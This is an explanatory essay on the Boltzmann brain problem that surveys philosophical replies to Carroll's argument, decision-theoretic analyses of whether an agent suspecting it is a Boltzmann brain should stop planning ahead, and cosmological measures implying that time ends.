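Elga therefore answers step 5 of Carroll's argument by holding that someone who believes in a large universe does not automatically lose every reason to believe in it. He agrees with Carroll that we should reject the large universe in case A, but he doesn't need a special rule for self-undermining theories to reach that conclusion. On his view, whether we should reject the large universe depends on whether case A describes our situation.

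### Whether ordered experience counts against being a Boltzmann brain

Case A relies on a premise that Elga takes from Page and from Sinan Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield. A brain that forms at random can have any experience a brain is capable of, and most such experiences are probably meaningless jumbles. An ordinary observer's experiences have to be coherent enough to keep track of real surroundings. Any particular coherent experience is therefore much rarer among Boltzmann brains than among ordinary observers.

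Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, turns this into a formula. Suppose there are N_O possible ordered observations and N_D disordered ones. In theory T1 there are only ordinary observers, who make each ordered observation n times. Theory T2 has the same ordinary observers, plus Boltzmann brains that make every possible observation, ordered or not, p times each. The likelihood of one particular ordered observation is its share of all observations in the theory:

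P(observation | T1) = 1 / N_O,

P(observation | T2) = (n + p) / [(n + p) N_O + p N_D].

With 10 ordered observations, 990 disordered ones, n = 1 and p = 100, the likelihoods are 0.1 and about 0.001, so a single ordered observation favours T1 by a factor of about 99.

Adding Boltzmann brains hardly changes this factor, which can never exceed 1 + N_D/N_O, or 100 in the example. In the standard argument, the factor grows with the number of Boltzmann brains and reaches e^(10^122) for universe B. Page's argument therefore makes it easier for a theory with Boltzmann brains to be favored for its simplicity, though he expects N_D/N_O to be so large that this seldom happens.

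In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad observes that nobody has precisely defined a disordered experience. He notes that the premise could fail if fluctuations, or the brain states capable of producing experience, strongly favour ordered experiences. He thinks it is reasonable to assume they don't until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

A more serious difficulty is that Carroll insists on comparing only observers with exactly our data. In the numerical example, T2 contains our observation 101 times, 100 of them in Boltzmann brains. Someone who believed T2 should still be 99% confident of being a Boltzmann brain, however many other brains have jumbled experiences. Page's argument lowers our credence in T2 without lowering the chance that we are Boltzmann brains if T2 is true.

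Even the case against T2 disappears under Carroll's version of FNC, since both theories contain someone with our data. The brains with jumbled experiences matter only under a rule like SSA, which lets observers with different data affect the likelihood. Hartle and Srednicki called this the selection fallacy in their example, where the other observers were Jovians. Page has defended such likelihoods, so he can accept the consequence. Elga acknowledges that his model assumes a rule in the spirit of SSA.

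Such a rule lets Page avoid Carroll's special prior, but it has the same odd consequence that Elga used against that prior. If Elga's machine would respond to a nuclear war by creating countless minds with jumbled experiences, those minds would make our ordered experiences a smaller share of the total in any future with a war. Building the machine would therefore make war seem less likely.

### Unequal credences for identical observers

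The premise about ordered experience can also support the opposite verdict on the theory. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, compare being a Boltzmann brain (BB) directly with being an ordinary observer (OO):

P(BB | E) / P(OO | E) = [P(BB) / P(OO)] × [P(E | BB) / P(E | OO)].

These replies assume that before learning any cosmology, we were entitled to be confident that we are ordinary. If the prior odds of being a Boltzmann brain are 1 to 100, the evidence would have to favour being one by 100 to 1 to make the odds even. But coherent experience is less likely for a Boltzmann brain, so having it lowers the odds.

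They reach the same result if evidence consists of facts about one's surroundings, such as that there is an apple here. A universe full of fluctuations probably contains apples somewhere, but a Boltzmann brain almost always floats in empty space, so it is very unlikely to have an apple in front of it.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield conclude that we can accept a theory full of Boltzmann brains and remain confident that we are not among them. Evidence can support the theory, and the theory can make it more likely that we are Boltzmann brains, without the evidence making that more likely. They illustrate this with a roulette wheel. Learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 would make it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. Yet if the ball landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

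Dogramaci and Schoenfield also consider the hypothesis that one is a Boltzmann brain with exactly one's present experiences. They accept that the evidence makes this hypothesis more probable, just as seeming to see a cup of coffee makes it more probable that one is hallucinating coffee, though not that one is hallucinating in general. They are right about how the probability changes, but Carroll asks how high it should be for someone who accepts the theory and knows that nearly all observers with her data are Boltzmann brains. To keep it low, Dogramaci and Schoenfield have to say that she may give more credence to being one of these observers than to being any of the others.

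David Builes rejects Carroll's argument in a 2024 paper. His principle of Center Indifference applies to positions, each consisting of a person and a time. It requires equal credence in any two positions that belong to the same possible world and fit your evidence equally well. If the universe contains 1,000 observers with your experiences and 999 are Boltzmann brains, your credence in being one must be 99.9%.

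Maggiani and Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, both summarise Builes's reasoning. When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler or more explanatory one. But two positions in the same world involve the same objective facts, so neither can be simpler or more explanatory. Someone whose prior favours positions with shorter descriptions would reject this step. Builes suggests avoiding scepticism through presentism, the view that only the present exists. He would then require indifference only among observers who exist now, which excludes Boltzmann brains in the distant future. This doesn't help if the universe is large enough to contain Boltzmann brains today.

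Dogramaci and Schoenfield try to show that Center Indifference has absurd consequences. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Their argument runs as follows:

1. By Center Indifference, you are more likely to be a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if it is false.
2. It follows that H is more likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are ordinary.
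3. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random and can't support H, so the probability of H stays below 1/2.
4. Therefore, the probability of H is also below 1/2 if you are ordinary, whatever your evidence is.

Suppose you knew that you were ordinary, examined an enormous sample of brains that had the same evidence as you, and found that all of them were Boltzmann brains. By step 4, you still couldn't conclude that H was probably true. Dogramaci and Schoenfield find this absurd and give up Center Indifference.

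Pittard agrees that the conclusion is absurd but thinks the error is in step 3. He imagines a universe in which only 10% of brains with coherent experiences are Boltzmann brains, and in which you remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. An ordinary observer who tosses 100 coins has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of this result. A Boltzmann brain's memory is random, so it is as likely to remember 100 tails as any other number from 0 to 100, a chance of about 1 in 100. Among brains that remember 100 tails, Boltzmann brains therefore outnumber ordinary observers by about 10^27 to 1, even though they are a minority overall.

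Random evidence can thus make H probable because ordinary observers hardly ever have it. Pittard also points out that the four steps would work just as well for someone drawing a random mind from a simulated population, where ordinary statistics clearly apply and nobody is unsure who they are. His reply removes this objection to Center Indifference. Dogramaci and Schoenfield can still deny the principle, but they need another reason why an observer may favour herself over her exact duplicates.

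Avni (2023), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, accepts much more of the sceptical conclusion. He argues that it may be rational to believe one's brain is probably extraterrestrial. He also argues that cosmologists shouldn't change their methods in response. Pittard objects to Avni's assumption that an ordinary observer who remembers strong evidence for Boltzmann brains should believe the theory. If Center Indifference is true, it may be more reasonable for her to suspect that her memories of the evidence are misleading.

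### Wallace's two kinds of evidence

In a 2023 paper, David Wallace reaches Carroll's conclusion using only the laws of probability and two assumptions. Dogramaci and Schoenfield explain that he distinguishes *primary* evidence, such as the results of experiments, from *proximal* evidence, such as the journal articles and memories through which we learn about those results. Let R be the claim that our proximal evidence E is a reliable guide to the primary evidence. Wallace assumes that R is very probable given E, and very improbable given E together with a self-undermining theory T. The theory must then be improbable, because

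P(T | E) ≤ P(not R | E) / P(not R | E and T).

Suppose there is a 1% chance overall that our records are unreliable, and a 99.9% chance if T is true. The probability of T is then at most 0.01/0.999, or about 1%. If it were higher, the possibility of T alone would raise the overall chance of unreliable records above 1%.

Wallace's proof shows why confidence in our records is incompatible with confidence in such a theory. Unlike Carroll, Wallace doesn't have to judge the theory before seeing any evidence. He remains neutral on whether his assumptions hold in any particular case. Dogramaci and Schoenfield object that a sceptic would reject his first assumption. They add that some cases don't fit his division of evidence into two kinds, such as someone looking out and seeing a universe full of Boltzmann brains.

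Pittard thinks Wallace moves too quickly from giving sceptical scenarios a low prior to trusting our records. Suppose the prior probability of having our evidence and being misled by it is only one in a million. If the prior probability of having that evidence at all is two in a million, someone who has it still has a 50% chance of being misled.

This matters to everyone who rejects the theory but accepts Center Indifference. Pittard asks what they should think if Boltzmann brains gained as much apparent scientific support as the existence of many galaxies. Either cosmologists would have drawn a false conclusion from an extraordinary amount of evidence, or the evidence would not exist and we would be dreaming, hallucinating or the victims of a hoax. The first possibility would let us keep trusting our senses and memories, but it could eventually become less plausible than the second. Pittard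 concedes that the present evidence is far too weak to require this choice. Cosmology is unsettled, and it would not be very surprising if its leading model were wrong about the distant future.

### Evidence and consciousness outside the head

Some philosophers reject the assumption that a Boltzmann brain could share our evidence. According to externalists about evidence, such as Timothy Williamson, what we know about our surroundings is part of our evidence. A woman who sees her hand has evidence that she has a hand. A Boltzmann brain that only seems to see one doesn't have this evidence, so the woman can rule out being that brain and keep the theory that predicts such brains.

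Maggiani objects that the inhabitants of larger fluctuations, such as solar systems or galaxies, would see and touch real objects just as we do. Externalism might protect our knowledge of our hands, but probably not our knowledge of cosmology or the distant past, which supports the theory.

Saad applies externalism to consciousness itself. He suggests that two physically identical brains can have different experiences, and that a Boltzmann brain has none. One theory of this kind holds that a brain state is an experience of a blue triangle only if it would vary with the presence of blue triangles under the right conditions. A Boltzmann brain's states don't vary with anything in this way, so on this theory it isn't conscious. A conscious person could then be sure that she isn't a Boltzmann brain, even if the universe contained countless physical copies of her brain.

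Larger fluctuations cause trouble here too. Saad calls a fluctuation that contains creatures and their surroundings a Boltzmann bubble. If the bubble extends only two metres around someone, the tracking theory can still deny that she is conscious. But some bubbles are large enough for observers to perceive their surroundings normally. Defining the right conditions in terms of evolution would exclude any bubble too small for its inhabitants to have evolved in it. The inhabitants of still larger fluctuations would be conscious but couldn't trust their astronomical data, and Saad admits that the instability objection has some force in that case.

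Saad therefore proposes a more radical theory, in which the distribution of experiences depends on the state of the entire universe. On this theory, the correct way to assign experiences to physical systems is the one that best balances simplicity with the amount of knowledge in the world. An assignment that makes countless deceived fluctuations conscious does poorly by this standard. The theory would let us keep the cosmology whatever size the fluctuations were, but whether a brain is conscious could depend on events billions of light-years away or in the distant future. Pittard considers even milder versions strange, because they make a brain's experiences directly sensitive to things outside it. Saad acknowledges that his approach creates its own fine-tuning problem about the laws that connect matter and mind.

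### A cosmological model with limited scope

Maggiani accepts the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, but rejects its prediction of Boltzmann brains. He argues that ΛCDM is an effective theory, which describes the world well within a certain range and shouldn't be trusted beyond it.

Maggiani thinks ΛCDM is an approximation that becomes unreliable over immense periods of time. Physicists use a similar approximation when they treat a solid as a continuous material, although it consists of atoms. This works well at large scales, but some of the calculations give infinite results at short distances, so physicists stop them at about the size of an atom, 0.1 nanometres. Maggiani notes that quantum field theory, the basis of particle physics, also gives infinite results at short distances, and many philosophers think it approximates some deeper theory. In the case of ΛCDM, we have no observations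 from anywhere near the era in which Boltzmann brains would predominate, and a deeper theory might prevent that era through vacuum decay or changing dark energy.

Evidence about the universe so far can then support ΛCDM as a description of that period without supporting its extension into the endless future. Maggiani gives the extended version a low prior, as he would any specific scientific theory, but not so low that evidence could never raise it. He argues that the evidence can't raise it much, because the extended version makes that evidence untrustworthy.

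How strongly an experience supports universes with Boltzmann brains depends on the rule for self-locating credence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), and under a related rule called compartmentalized conditionalization, almost any detailed experience is strong evidence for universes with enormous numbers of observers. Maggiani gives the example of a medieval peasant looking at a cloud of a particular shape. Universes with Boltzmann brains are very likely to contain someone with exactly his experience, while many others are not, so the peasant would have strong evidence for Boltzmann brains without knowing any cosmology. Maggiani sets both rules aside for this reason, but the example doesn't show that they are false.

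The comparison with quantum field theory also has a weakness, because that theory's calculations fail at short distances, while the equations of ΛCDM don't fail in the far future. By their "breakdown", Maggiani means the difficulty of having evidence for a theory that predicts so many Boltzmann brains. The risk of extrapolating from about 10^10 years of history to e^(10^66) years is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't show that it is false. Maggiani also concedes that even if each theory with Boltzmann brains is improbable, all of them together might not be. To be confident that we are not Boltzmann brains, we still have to assume that universes full of them are improbable as a group.

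## Whether an agent that suspects it is a Boltzmann brain would stop planning ahead

Someone who has read these replies may still think she might be a Boltzmann brain. She may even have a high credence in this, though Elga and Pittard both doubt that such a credence could be justified. Whether she should stop saving for next year, when a Boltzmann brain would no longer exist, depends on what her choices would be worth to her if she were one.

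### When the Boltzmann brain case cancels

Let p be her credence that she is a Boltzmann brain. For any act a, let U_O(a) be its value to her if she is an ordinary observer and U_B(a) its value if she is a Boltzmann brain. The expected utility of the act is

EU(a) = (1 − p) U_O(a) + p U_B(a).

To choose between acts a and b, she needs only the difference:

EU(a) − EU(b) = (1 − p) [U_O(a) − U_O(b)] + p [U_B(a) − U_B(b)].

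If nothing a Boltzmann brain does makes any difference to what it values, the second bracket is zero, which leaves an ordinary observer's comparison multiplied by 1 − p. This factor is positive whenever p is below 1, so it can shrink the difference between two acts but never reverse it. If saving is worth 10 to an ordinary observer and spending is worth 4, someone who is 99.9999% sure of being a Boltzmann brain still prefers saving, by 0.000006 units. She would have no reason to prefer either only if p were exactly 1.

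A commenter in *A Boltzmann brain question*, an online discussion, argues that when making decisions, you can safely treat as false any claim that implies none of your actions matter, because if the claim is true, acting as if it were false does no harm. A commenter on *Forcing Anthropics*, a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly argues that even if we conclude that we are very probably Boltzmann brains, we should decide as if we were not, because there is no point in acting on a random environment.

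This is a rule for acting, not a reason to believe anything. Suppose a passenger in a lift hears a bang and suspects that the cable has snapped. Pressing the button for her floor helps only if the cable is intact, so she may as well press it, however likely she thinks it is that the lift is falling. Pressing it doesn't make the cable any more likely to be intact. But if she could use her last seconds to say goodbye to a friend beside her, the chance that the lift is falling would affect her choice.

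Some people doubt that anyone could follow the rule. In the discussion of *Forcing Anthropics*, one commenter says he would reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain as useless, even if he saw a convincing argument that the chance was 95%. Another answers that people who really believe their actions mean nothing stop functioning rather than carry on by pretending otherwise. That may be true of people, but an agent that simply maximizes expected utility would have no such difficulty.

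### When a moment is worth something

An obvious reply to the rule in *A Boltzmann brain question* is that a Boltzmann brain still has a fraction of a second left, so it should use it to think the most enjoyable thoughts it can. If this is possible, the second bracket is no longer zero.

Suppose the agent can either enjoy 1 unit of utility now or save for 10 units later. It gets the 1 unit whether or not it is a Boltzmann brain, but only an ordinary observer lives to receive the 10. Enjoying is therefore worth 1, and saving is worth 10(1 − p). Enjoying is better when

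1 > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.9.

More generally, a pleasure worth m now beats a reward worth L later when p > 1 − m/L. The view that one should live only for the present moment because one is probably a Boltzmann brain could be called momentism.

If someone is certain that she lives in universe B, the odds that she is a fluctuation are about e^(10^122) to 1. A later reward would have to exceed the present pleasure by about the same factor. Suppose she could save 10^40 people in the distant future, and she values each life at 10^20 times the present pleasure. Saving them would be worth 10^60, or about e^138, times that pleasure, which is still far too little.

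But these odds apply only within universe B. Someone who thinks she may live in universe A, which has no Boltzmann brains, should be much less confident that she is one. Under Carroll's version of full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), our data favour neither universe, so her credence in being ordinary is almost exactly her credence in universe A.

| Credence in universe B | Credence in being ordinary | Later reward needed to beat 1 unit now |
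|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 100% | about e^(−10^122) | about e^(10^122) |

If she gives universe A even a 1% chance, any plan whose reward is more than a hundred times the pleasure she gives up is still worth following. But Neal's original rule can favour universe B by a factor of roughly 10^(3 × 10^10). In that case, even someone who began with equal priors would need a later reward about that many times the pleasure given up, so the 10^40 lives would again be too few.

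The top row of the table resembles the position Schwitzgebel (2017) defends in *1% Skepticism*. His 1% sceptic gives a credence of about 1% to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, including dreams, simulations and cosmological ones. He argues that this can affect how one behaves. If the whole 1% went to being a Boltzmann brain, it would change only choices that were already almost tied, such as 1 unit now against 1.005 units later.

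Pittard and Elga both allow that some other deception, such as a dream or a hoax, may be more likely. A dreamer usually wakes up, and the victim of a hoax will still need her savings next year. Someone could therefore doubt most of her beliefs about cosmology and still have most of her reasons to plan.

### Whether a Boltzmann brain can choose its next experience

A Boltzmann brain's choice can only affect what it experiences next, and there may be no next experience. The calculation so far leaves out this possibility, because it is based on the agent getting whatever pleasure it chooses.

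This is almost always true of Davenport and Olum's vacuum brains. The exponent in their probability grows in proportion to how long they last, from about e^(−10^50) for a tenth of a second to e^(−2 × 10^50) for two tenths. Of the brains that last a tenth of a second, only about one in e^(10^50) lasts another tenth.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety and decision theory, points out that this formula makes a single brain lasting two seconds exactly as probable as two unconnected brains lasting one second each. He suggests that nothing connects the moments of a vacuum brain, so a long-lived one is just a series of shorter ones that happen to fit together. If so, the brain's decision to be happy doesn't affect whether it then feels pleasure or pain. Armstrong adds that he may have misunderstood the physics.

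Brains that form from the horizon's heat are made of real matter and obey the usual laws. Armstrong generously assumes that a bare brain in cold, empty space would function normally for about a second, and during that second its decisions could cause its experiences. In *Boltzmann brain blackouts* (2022), the philosopher Alexander Pruss says that if a theory predicts many more Boltzmann brains than evolved ones, it also predicts that you are about to black out.

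If a Boltzmann brain's next experience doesn't depend on its choice, it gives the brain no reason to choose one act over another, even if the experience is likely to be unpleasant. Suppose the brain has a 30% chance of a pleasure worth 1 and a 70% chance of a pain worth −1, whatever it decides. The expected value of the experience is then −0.4 for every act.

Let c be the probability that a Boltzmann brain lasts long enough, and works well enough, for its choice to produce the pleasure. Leaving out random experiences that are the same for both acts, enjoying is worth (1 − p)m + pcm, and saving is worth (1 − p)L. Enjoying is better when

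c × p / (1 − p) > L/m − 1.

With a reward of 10 units, a pleasure of 1 unit and c = 1, the odds of being a Boltzmann brain must exceed 9 to 1, which is a credence of 0.9, the same threshold as before. If only one brain in a hundred can carry out its choice, the odds must exceed 900 to 1, a credence of about 0.999.

This makes long-term planning much safer for someone who merely suspects that she is a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't help someone who is certain she is in universe B. Even if c were as low as e^(−10^50), multiplying it by odds of e^(10^122) would leave e^(10^122 − 10^50), which is still about e^(10^122). The pleasure stops mattering only if c is below about e^(−10^122), and some fluctuations surely last a second or more.

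The same arithmetic limits what she can learn by waiting. Yudkowsky, in *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, treats continued order as strong evidence against a universe full of Boltzmann brains, much as Gott does. But suppose she trusts her memory of having waited and remains certain that she is in universe B, and that only one Boltzmann brain in 10^100 lasts ten seconds. Surviving ten seconds then reduces the odds that she is one from e^(10^122) to e^(10^122 − 230).

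### Expecting life to go on as usual

A more radical proposal is that the number of Boltzmann brains has no bearing on what you should expect next. In *Realism about the external world*, Markus Müller defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism in a debate with his co-author, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen. According to Müller, you are at any moment a pattern of information, which he calls a self state. Many brains may carry the same pattern, but you are not any one of them. Asking whether you are really the ordinary observer or the Boltzmann brain is like asking whether the number five is really the fingers on your left hand or those on your right.

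Müller thinks it still makes sense to ask what happens to you next. He holds that each possible next state has the probability that an ideal method of induction would assign it. Roughly, a next state is more probable if a short computer program can generate it together with your present state. Because everyday life follows regular patterns, "business as usual" should be far more probable than sudden heat and disintegration.

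Müller considers only Boltzmann brains that survive a little longer than most, and accepts that these would typically still outnumber ordinary observers. His result doesn't depend on how many there are. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) says that, in practice, an agent shouldn't bet on a Boltzmann brain's future merely because such brains are more numerous. It also warns that this is one theory's prediction and doesn't eliminate the problem for cosmology as a whole.

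McQueen objects that a self state must include more than conscious experience. Someone in dreamless sleep also has a self state, which must contain enough information to make it likely that she will wake up. A Boltzmann brain's self state might then include the effects that its surroundings are already having on the outer layers of its cortex. If it does, disintegration would be the natural continuation, just as falling is for an insect that has walked over the edge of a table. Müller's rule would therefore preserve long-term plans only if the self state leaves out signs of the coming disintegration.

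### Armstrong's causal and functional versions

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong tries to find the right decision in puzzles such as Sleeping Beauty without first calculating the probability of being each observer. He finds that the answer depends on whether the agents are selfish or altruistic. He has also applied decision theory to Boltzmann brains, where the agent's attitude to others matters even more.

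Armstrong divides what an agent values into U, the state of the outside world, and H, happiness. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its own act will bring about. The Boltzmann brains that matter to it are its exact copies, because it might be one of them. If P_B is the probability that it is, the expected utility of act a is

P_B [U_B(a) + H_B(a)] + (1 − P_B) [U(a) + H(a)].

A Boltzmann brain that lasts ten seconds or less can do almost nothing to the outside world, so Armstrong drops U_B(a). This leaves

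P_B H_B(a) + (1 − P_B) [U(a) + H(a)].

In functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that other beings may also be following. It asks what would happen if all of them gave the same output. For an agent that also wants everyone to be happy, Armstrong's formula is

U(a) + H(a) + Σ P(b) H_b(a).

The sum runs over every Boltzmann brain b that would choose a if and only if the agent does, and P(b) is the probability that b exists. The agent's credence that it is itself a Boltzmann brain doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose 1,000 such brains exist and each would gain 1 unit from choosing to be happy, while the agent would lose 9 units by not saving. The agent should choose to be happy, even if it knows it is an ordinary observer.

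Armstrong thinks it is easy to misapply this formula. Suppose 100 Boltzmann brains have matched you exactly up to now, and the chance arrangement of their atoms is about to make 50 of them happy and 50 sad. If you make yourself happy, the 50 happy brains go on matching you and the 50 sad ones stop. You have only selected which brains count as your copies, and 50 brains will be sad whatever you do.

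Armstrong compares this to a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends you a letter saying that your house has termites if and only if you won't pay him 1,000 pounds. The predictor sends the letter only when this is true. Your willingness to pay affects whether you receive the letter, but not whether you have termites. If you are the kind of person who pays, you receive it only when your house has no termites, which makes paying look like a way to protect the house. Armstrong regards trying to cheer up Boltzmann brains in this way as a standard error of evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news.

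Your decision makes a difference only if a Boltzmann brain reaches its own decision by the same reasoning, and that decision causes what the brain feels next. Armstrong concludes that concern for Boltzmann brains gives you a reason to cheer up only while you are thinking about them in this way. Becoming happier or more altruistic in general would not help them. Neither would learning to cheer yourself up more easily, since some Boltzmann brains will find it easy and others hard whatever you learn.

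One reader replied that an altruist who follows functional decision theory should think happy thoughts all the time. He argued that simpler decision procedures are more common among Boltzmann brains, and that his own is probably one of the simpler ones. His choice would then determine what the largest group of them chooses, so they would choose happiness if he did.

Whether the reply works depends on why the brains feel as they do. If the 50 sad brains are sad because of a chance arrangement of atoms, it doesn't matter how common the reader's procedure is, because no procedure produced their sadness. Another commenter made the related point that Boltzmann brains are hardly rational, since true and false thoughts are equally likely to occur in them. The reply is stronger for brains that survive long enough to think something through and feel the result. Even then, the reader has to show that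 procedures like his are especially common among them.

### Three kinds of goal

An agent might care only about the outside world. For example, its sole aim might be for a certain forest to still be standing in a thousand years. A lone Boltzmann brain can't protect a forest, so the second bracket is zero and the agent plans as before at any credence below 1 that it is a Boltzmann brain.

Whether the agent would stop planning ahead depends on its exact goal. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible to exist might be one of Carroll's larger fluctuation observers, with a desk, a piece of wire and a few seconds to live. It could spend those seconds bending the wire into a paper clip or planning a factory. If it were certain of universe B, making the single paper clip would be by far the better choice. Caring about the outside world preserves long-term planning only if small fluctuations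 can't achieve anything the agent values.

Whether an agent that cares only about its own experience would stop planning ahead depends on its credence p and the chance c that it can carry out its choice. This agent has the most reason to accept momentism, but it can also keep its plans most easily. If it gives universe A a reasonable share of its credence, it can ignore Boltzmann brains in most decisions.

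An agent that wants to maximize the total happiness of all observers can't protect its plans in this way. Suppose its credence in universe B is only one in a million. The expected number of Boltzmann brains is then 10^−6 × e^(10^122), which is still about e^(10^122). If its choice affects even a tiny fraction of them, their momentary happiness outweighs any happiness it could bring to ordinary observers. The agent avoids this only if its credence in universe B is less than about e^(−10^122) or it has some other reason to discount Boltzmann brains. Armstrong's argument about selecting copies may be a reason to discount brains that vanish at once, but not those that last long enough to act on their decisions.

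Concern for Boltzmann brains could also make such an agent plan much further ahead. If it thought most Boltzmann brains suffer, it would have a reason to look for ways to prevent them from forming, perhaps by making the vacuum decay. Since a single bubble of decayed vacuum can't fill space, this would be an extremely long-term project. It is also unclear whether the agent should want to succeed, because brains that form at random may be as likely to feel pleasure as pain.

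### Fluctuations that last

Suppose you can spend the next hour either lifting weights or eating chocolate. You enjoy the chocolate immediately, while the benefits of exercise come later. If you expect to dissolve soon, you might as well eat the chocolate.

One answer is that a Boltzmann brain would vanish almost at once, so anyone who survives long enough to carry out the choice is very probably ordinary and should spend the hour lifting weights. But some fluctuation observers last an hour. *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (Elga 2024) requires a Boltzmann brain to be conscious "at least for a little while" and sets no upper limit.

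For brains that form from the horizon's heat, the probability depends on mass and not directly on how long they last. A long life is improbable because it requires extra equipment, which adds mass. Armstrong's example is the longest moonwalk, which lasted more than seven and a half hours during the Apollo 17 mission. The spacesuit had a mass of about 82 kilograms, so an astronaut and suit together have a mass of less than 200 kilograms. If a one-kilogram brain has a probability of about e^(−10^69), a 200-kilogram astronaut has a probability of about e^(−2 × 10^71). Universe B lasts so long that it would still produce about e^(10^122) such astronauts, far more than its ordinary observers. Someone who was sure of universe B and had just spent an hour lifting weights should therefore still believe that she is a fluctuation observer.

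Such survivors are still extremely rare compared with short-lived brains. Armstrong at first thought that most moments of experience in heat-formed brains would belong to long-lived minds running on computers, because a little extra mass could keep a mind running much longer. Half a gram of matter and half a gram of antimatter contain enough energy to run a 20-watt brain for about 140,000 years. A reader found a mistake in the argument, and Armstrong corrected it.

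One extra gram makes a fluctuation rarer by a factor of about e^(10^66), but extends a one-second life to 140,000 years, a factor of only about 4.5 × 10^12, or e^29. Most moments of experience therefore belong to the smallest and shortest-lived brains. The reader compared this to a lottery with one prize of 1,000,000 pounds and 1,000 prizes of 100,000 pounds. If you hear that a few of your friends have won a million pounds between them, one of them probably won the top prize. But if you pick at random one of the pounds paid out, it almost certainly came from a smaller prize, because the smaller prizes add up to 100 million pounds.

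Even much larger fluctuations outnumber ordinary observers in universe B. A fluctuation with the Sun's mass, about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, has a probability of about e^(−2 × 10^99), so the universe would produce about e^(10^122) solar systems by chance. People in some of these could save for old age and live to spend the money. In universe B, someone whose pension pays off is therefore far more likely to live in a solar system that formed by chance than to be an ordinary observer.

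This gives long-term plans more value than in the earlier calculation, but not nearly enough to justify them. For every observer in such a solar system, about e^(2 × 10^99) observers with the same memories have only a moment left. A later reward would now have to exceed a moment's pleasure by roughly that factor, instead of e^(10^122).

### Choosing a policy for every copy

Another reason to lift weights is that your decision may concern others too. If you eat the chocolate, so does every ordinary observer who reasons exactly as you do, and they lose the benefits of exercise. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on the site Reducing Suffering, recommends thinking of yourself as all of your copies at once. You would then choose a policy, a rule that every copy follows in the same situation, without needing to work out which copy you are.

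A thought experiment in *Forcing Anthropics* shows how this changes a decision. Someone tosses a fair coin while you sleep. If it lands heads, a billion copies of you wake up in red rooms and one in a green room. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. In a version of a bet one commenter proposes, everyone in a red room can risk $1,000 to win $1 if the coin landed heads.

Suppose you wake up in a red room and still think the chance of heads is 1/2. If you consider only your own money, the bet has an expected loss of $499.50, so you should refuse it. But a policy of accepting wins your copies a total of $1 billion if the coin landed heads and loses only $1,000 if it landed tails. You should accept if you want your copies to have as much money as possible in total. If you give the billion copies together no more weight than the single copy, you should refuse. The best policy therefore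 depends on how you add up your copies' interests.

The same is true of Boltzmann brains. Let N_O be the number of your copies who are ordinary and N_B the number who are Boltzmann brains. A policy of saving instead of enjoying gains N_O(L − m) for the ordinary copies and costs the Boltzmann brains N_B × cm. Enjoying is the better policy when

c × N_B / N_O > L/m − 1.

This is the earlier condition with the ratio of copies in place of the odds. If an agent is certain it is in universe B and gives every copy equal weight, choosing policies instead of single acts makes no difference.

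It helps only someone who cares more about her ordinary copies, perhaps because only they have families, careers and a future that their choices can shape. One commenter on *Forcing Anthropics* similarly argues that the huge number of Boltzmann brains should affect, if anything, how we value outcomes rather than how probable we think they are. The preference is understandable, since a second of pleasure matters little compared with a whole life. But if there are e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains for every ordinary copy, and some of them can carry out their choices, she has to value that second at almost exactly zero.

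## Measures that imply a limited future

Some cosmological measures imply that even an ordinary observer, who won't fall apart within a second as a Boltzmann brain would, could have a limited future. Most measures count only what happens before a cutoff. If the cutoff falls during someone's life, the measure counts her early years and leaves out the later ones. Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues argue in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) that physicists should treat the cutoff as a real end of time, which observers can run into.

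### A cutoff that people can meet

Suppose every observer is born just before her watch shows 1 o'clock and dies just after it shows 2 o'clock. Let N_1 and N_2 be the numbers of observers who see 1 o'clock and 2 o'clock before the cutoff. Those born in the last hour before the cutoff see 1 o'clock but not 2 o'clock, so N_2 is smaller than N_1. If probabilities are relative frequencies, the probability that someone who has just seen 1 o'clock will never see 2 o'clock is 1 − N_2/N_1.

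This chance doesn't vanish as the cutoff moves outward, because the multiverse grows exponentially. Suppose births double every hour, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. After ten hours 1,023 people have been born, 512 of them in the last hour. After twenty hours the numbers are 1,048,575 and 524,288. However late the cutoff, it interrupts about half of all the lives that have begun. In general, if the population grows at a rate γ and each life lasts a time Δt, the interrupted share is

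1 − e^(−γΔt).

For the scale-factor cutoff, γ is about 3 per unit of scale-factor time. One unit lasts roughly 15 billion years in our universe, so the chance of reaching the cutoff is about 1 in 5 billion per year. A more careful calculation by Bousso and colleagues gives an average of 5 billion years left for this measure and 5.3 billion for the causal patch, which is related to the causal diamond and counts everything that can send a signal to the end of one path. The medians are lower, at 3.3 and 3.7 billion years respectively, because a minority of observers last much longer than average.

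Bousso and colleagues answer the objection that the cutoff is only a device for counting by comparing two civilizations that both grow exponentially. In one, births stop on a certain date and everyone lives out their hour. In the other, a comet kills everyone on that date. A historian whose records stop earlier would find many people in both who have seen 1 o'clock but not 2. These unfinished lives are an artifact of where the records stop in the first civilization, while some lives really do end early in the second. The historian could tell the difference with complete records, but an infinite universe has no well-defined frequencies until someone chooses a cutoff. Bousso and colleagues therefore hold that the cutoff itself defines what can happen.

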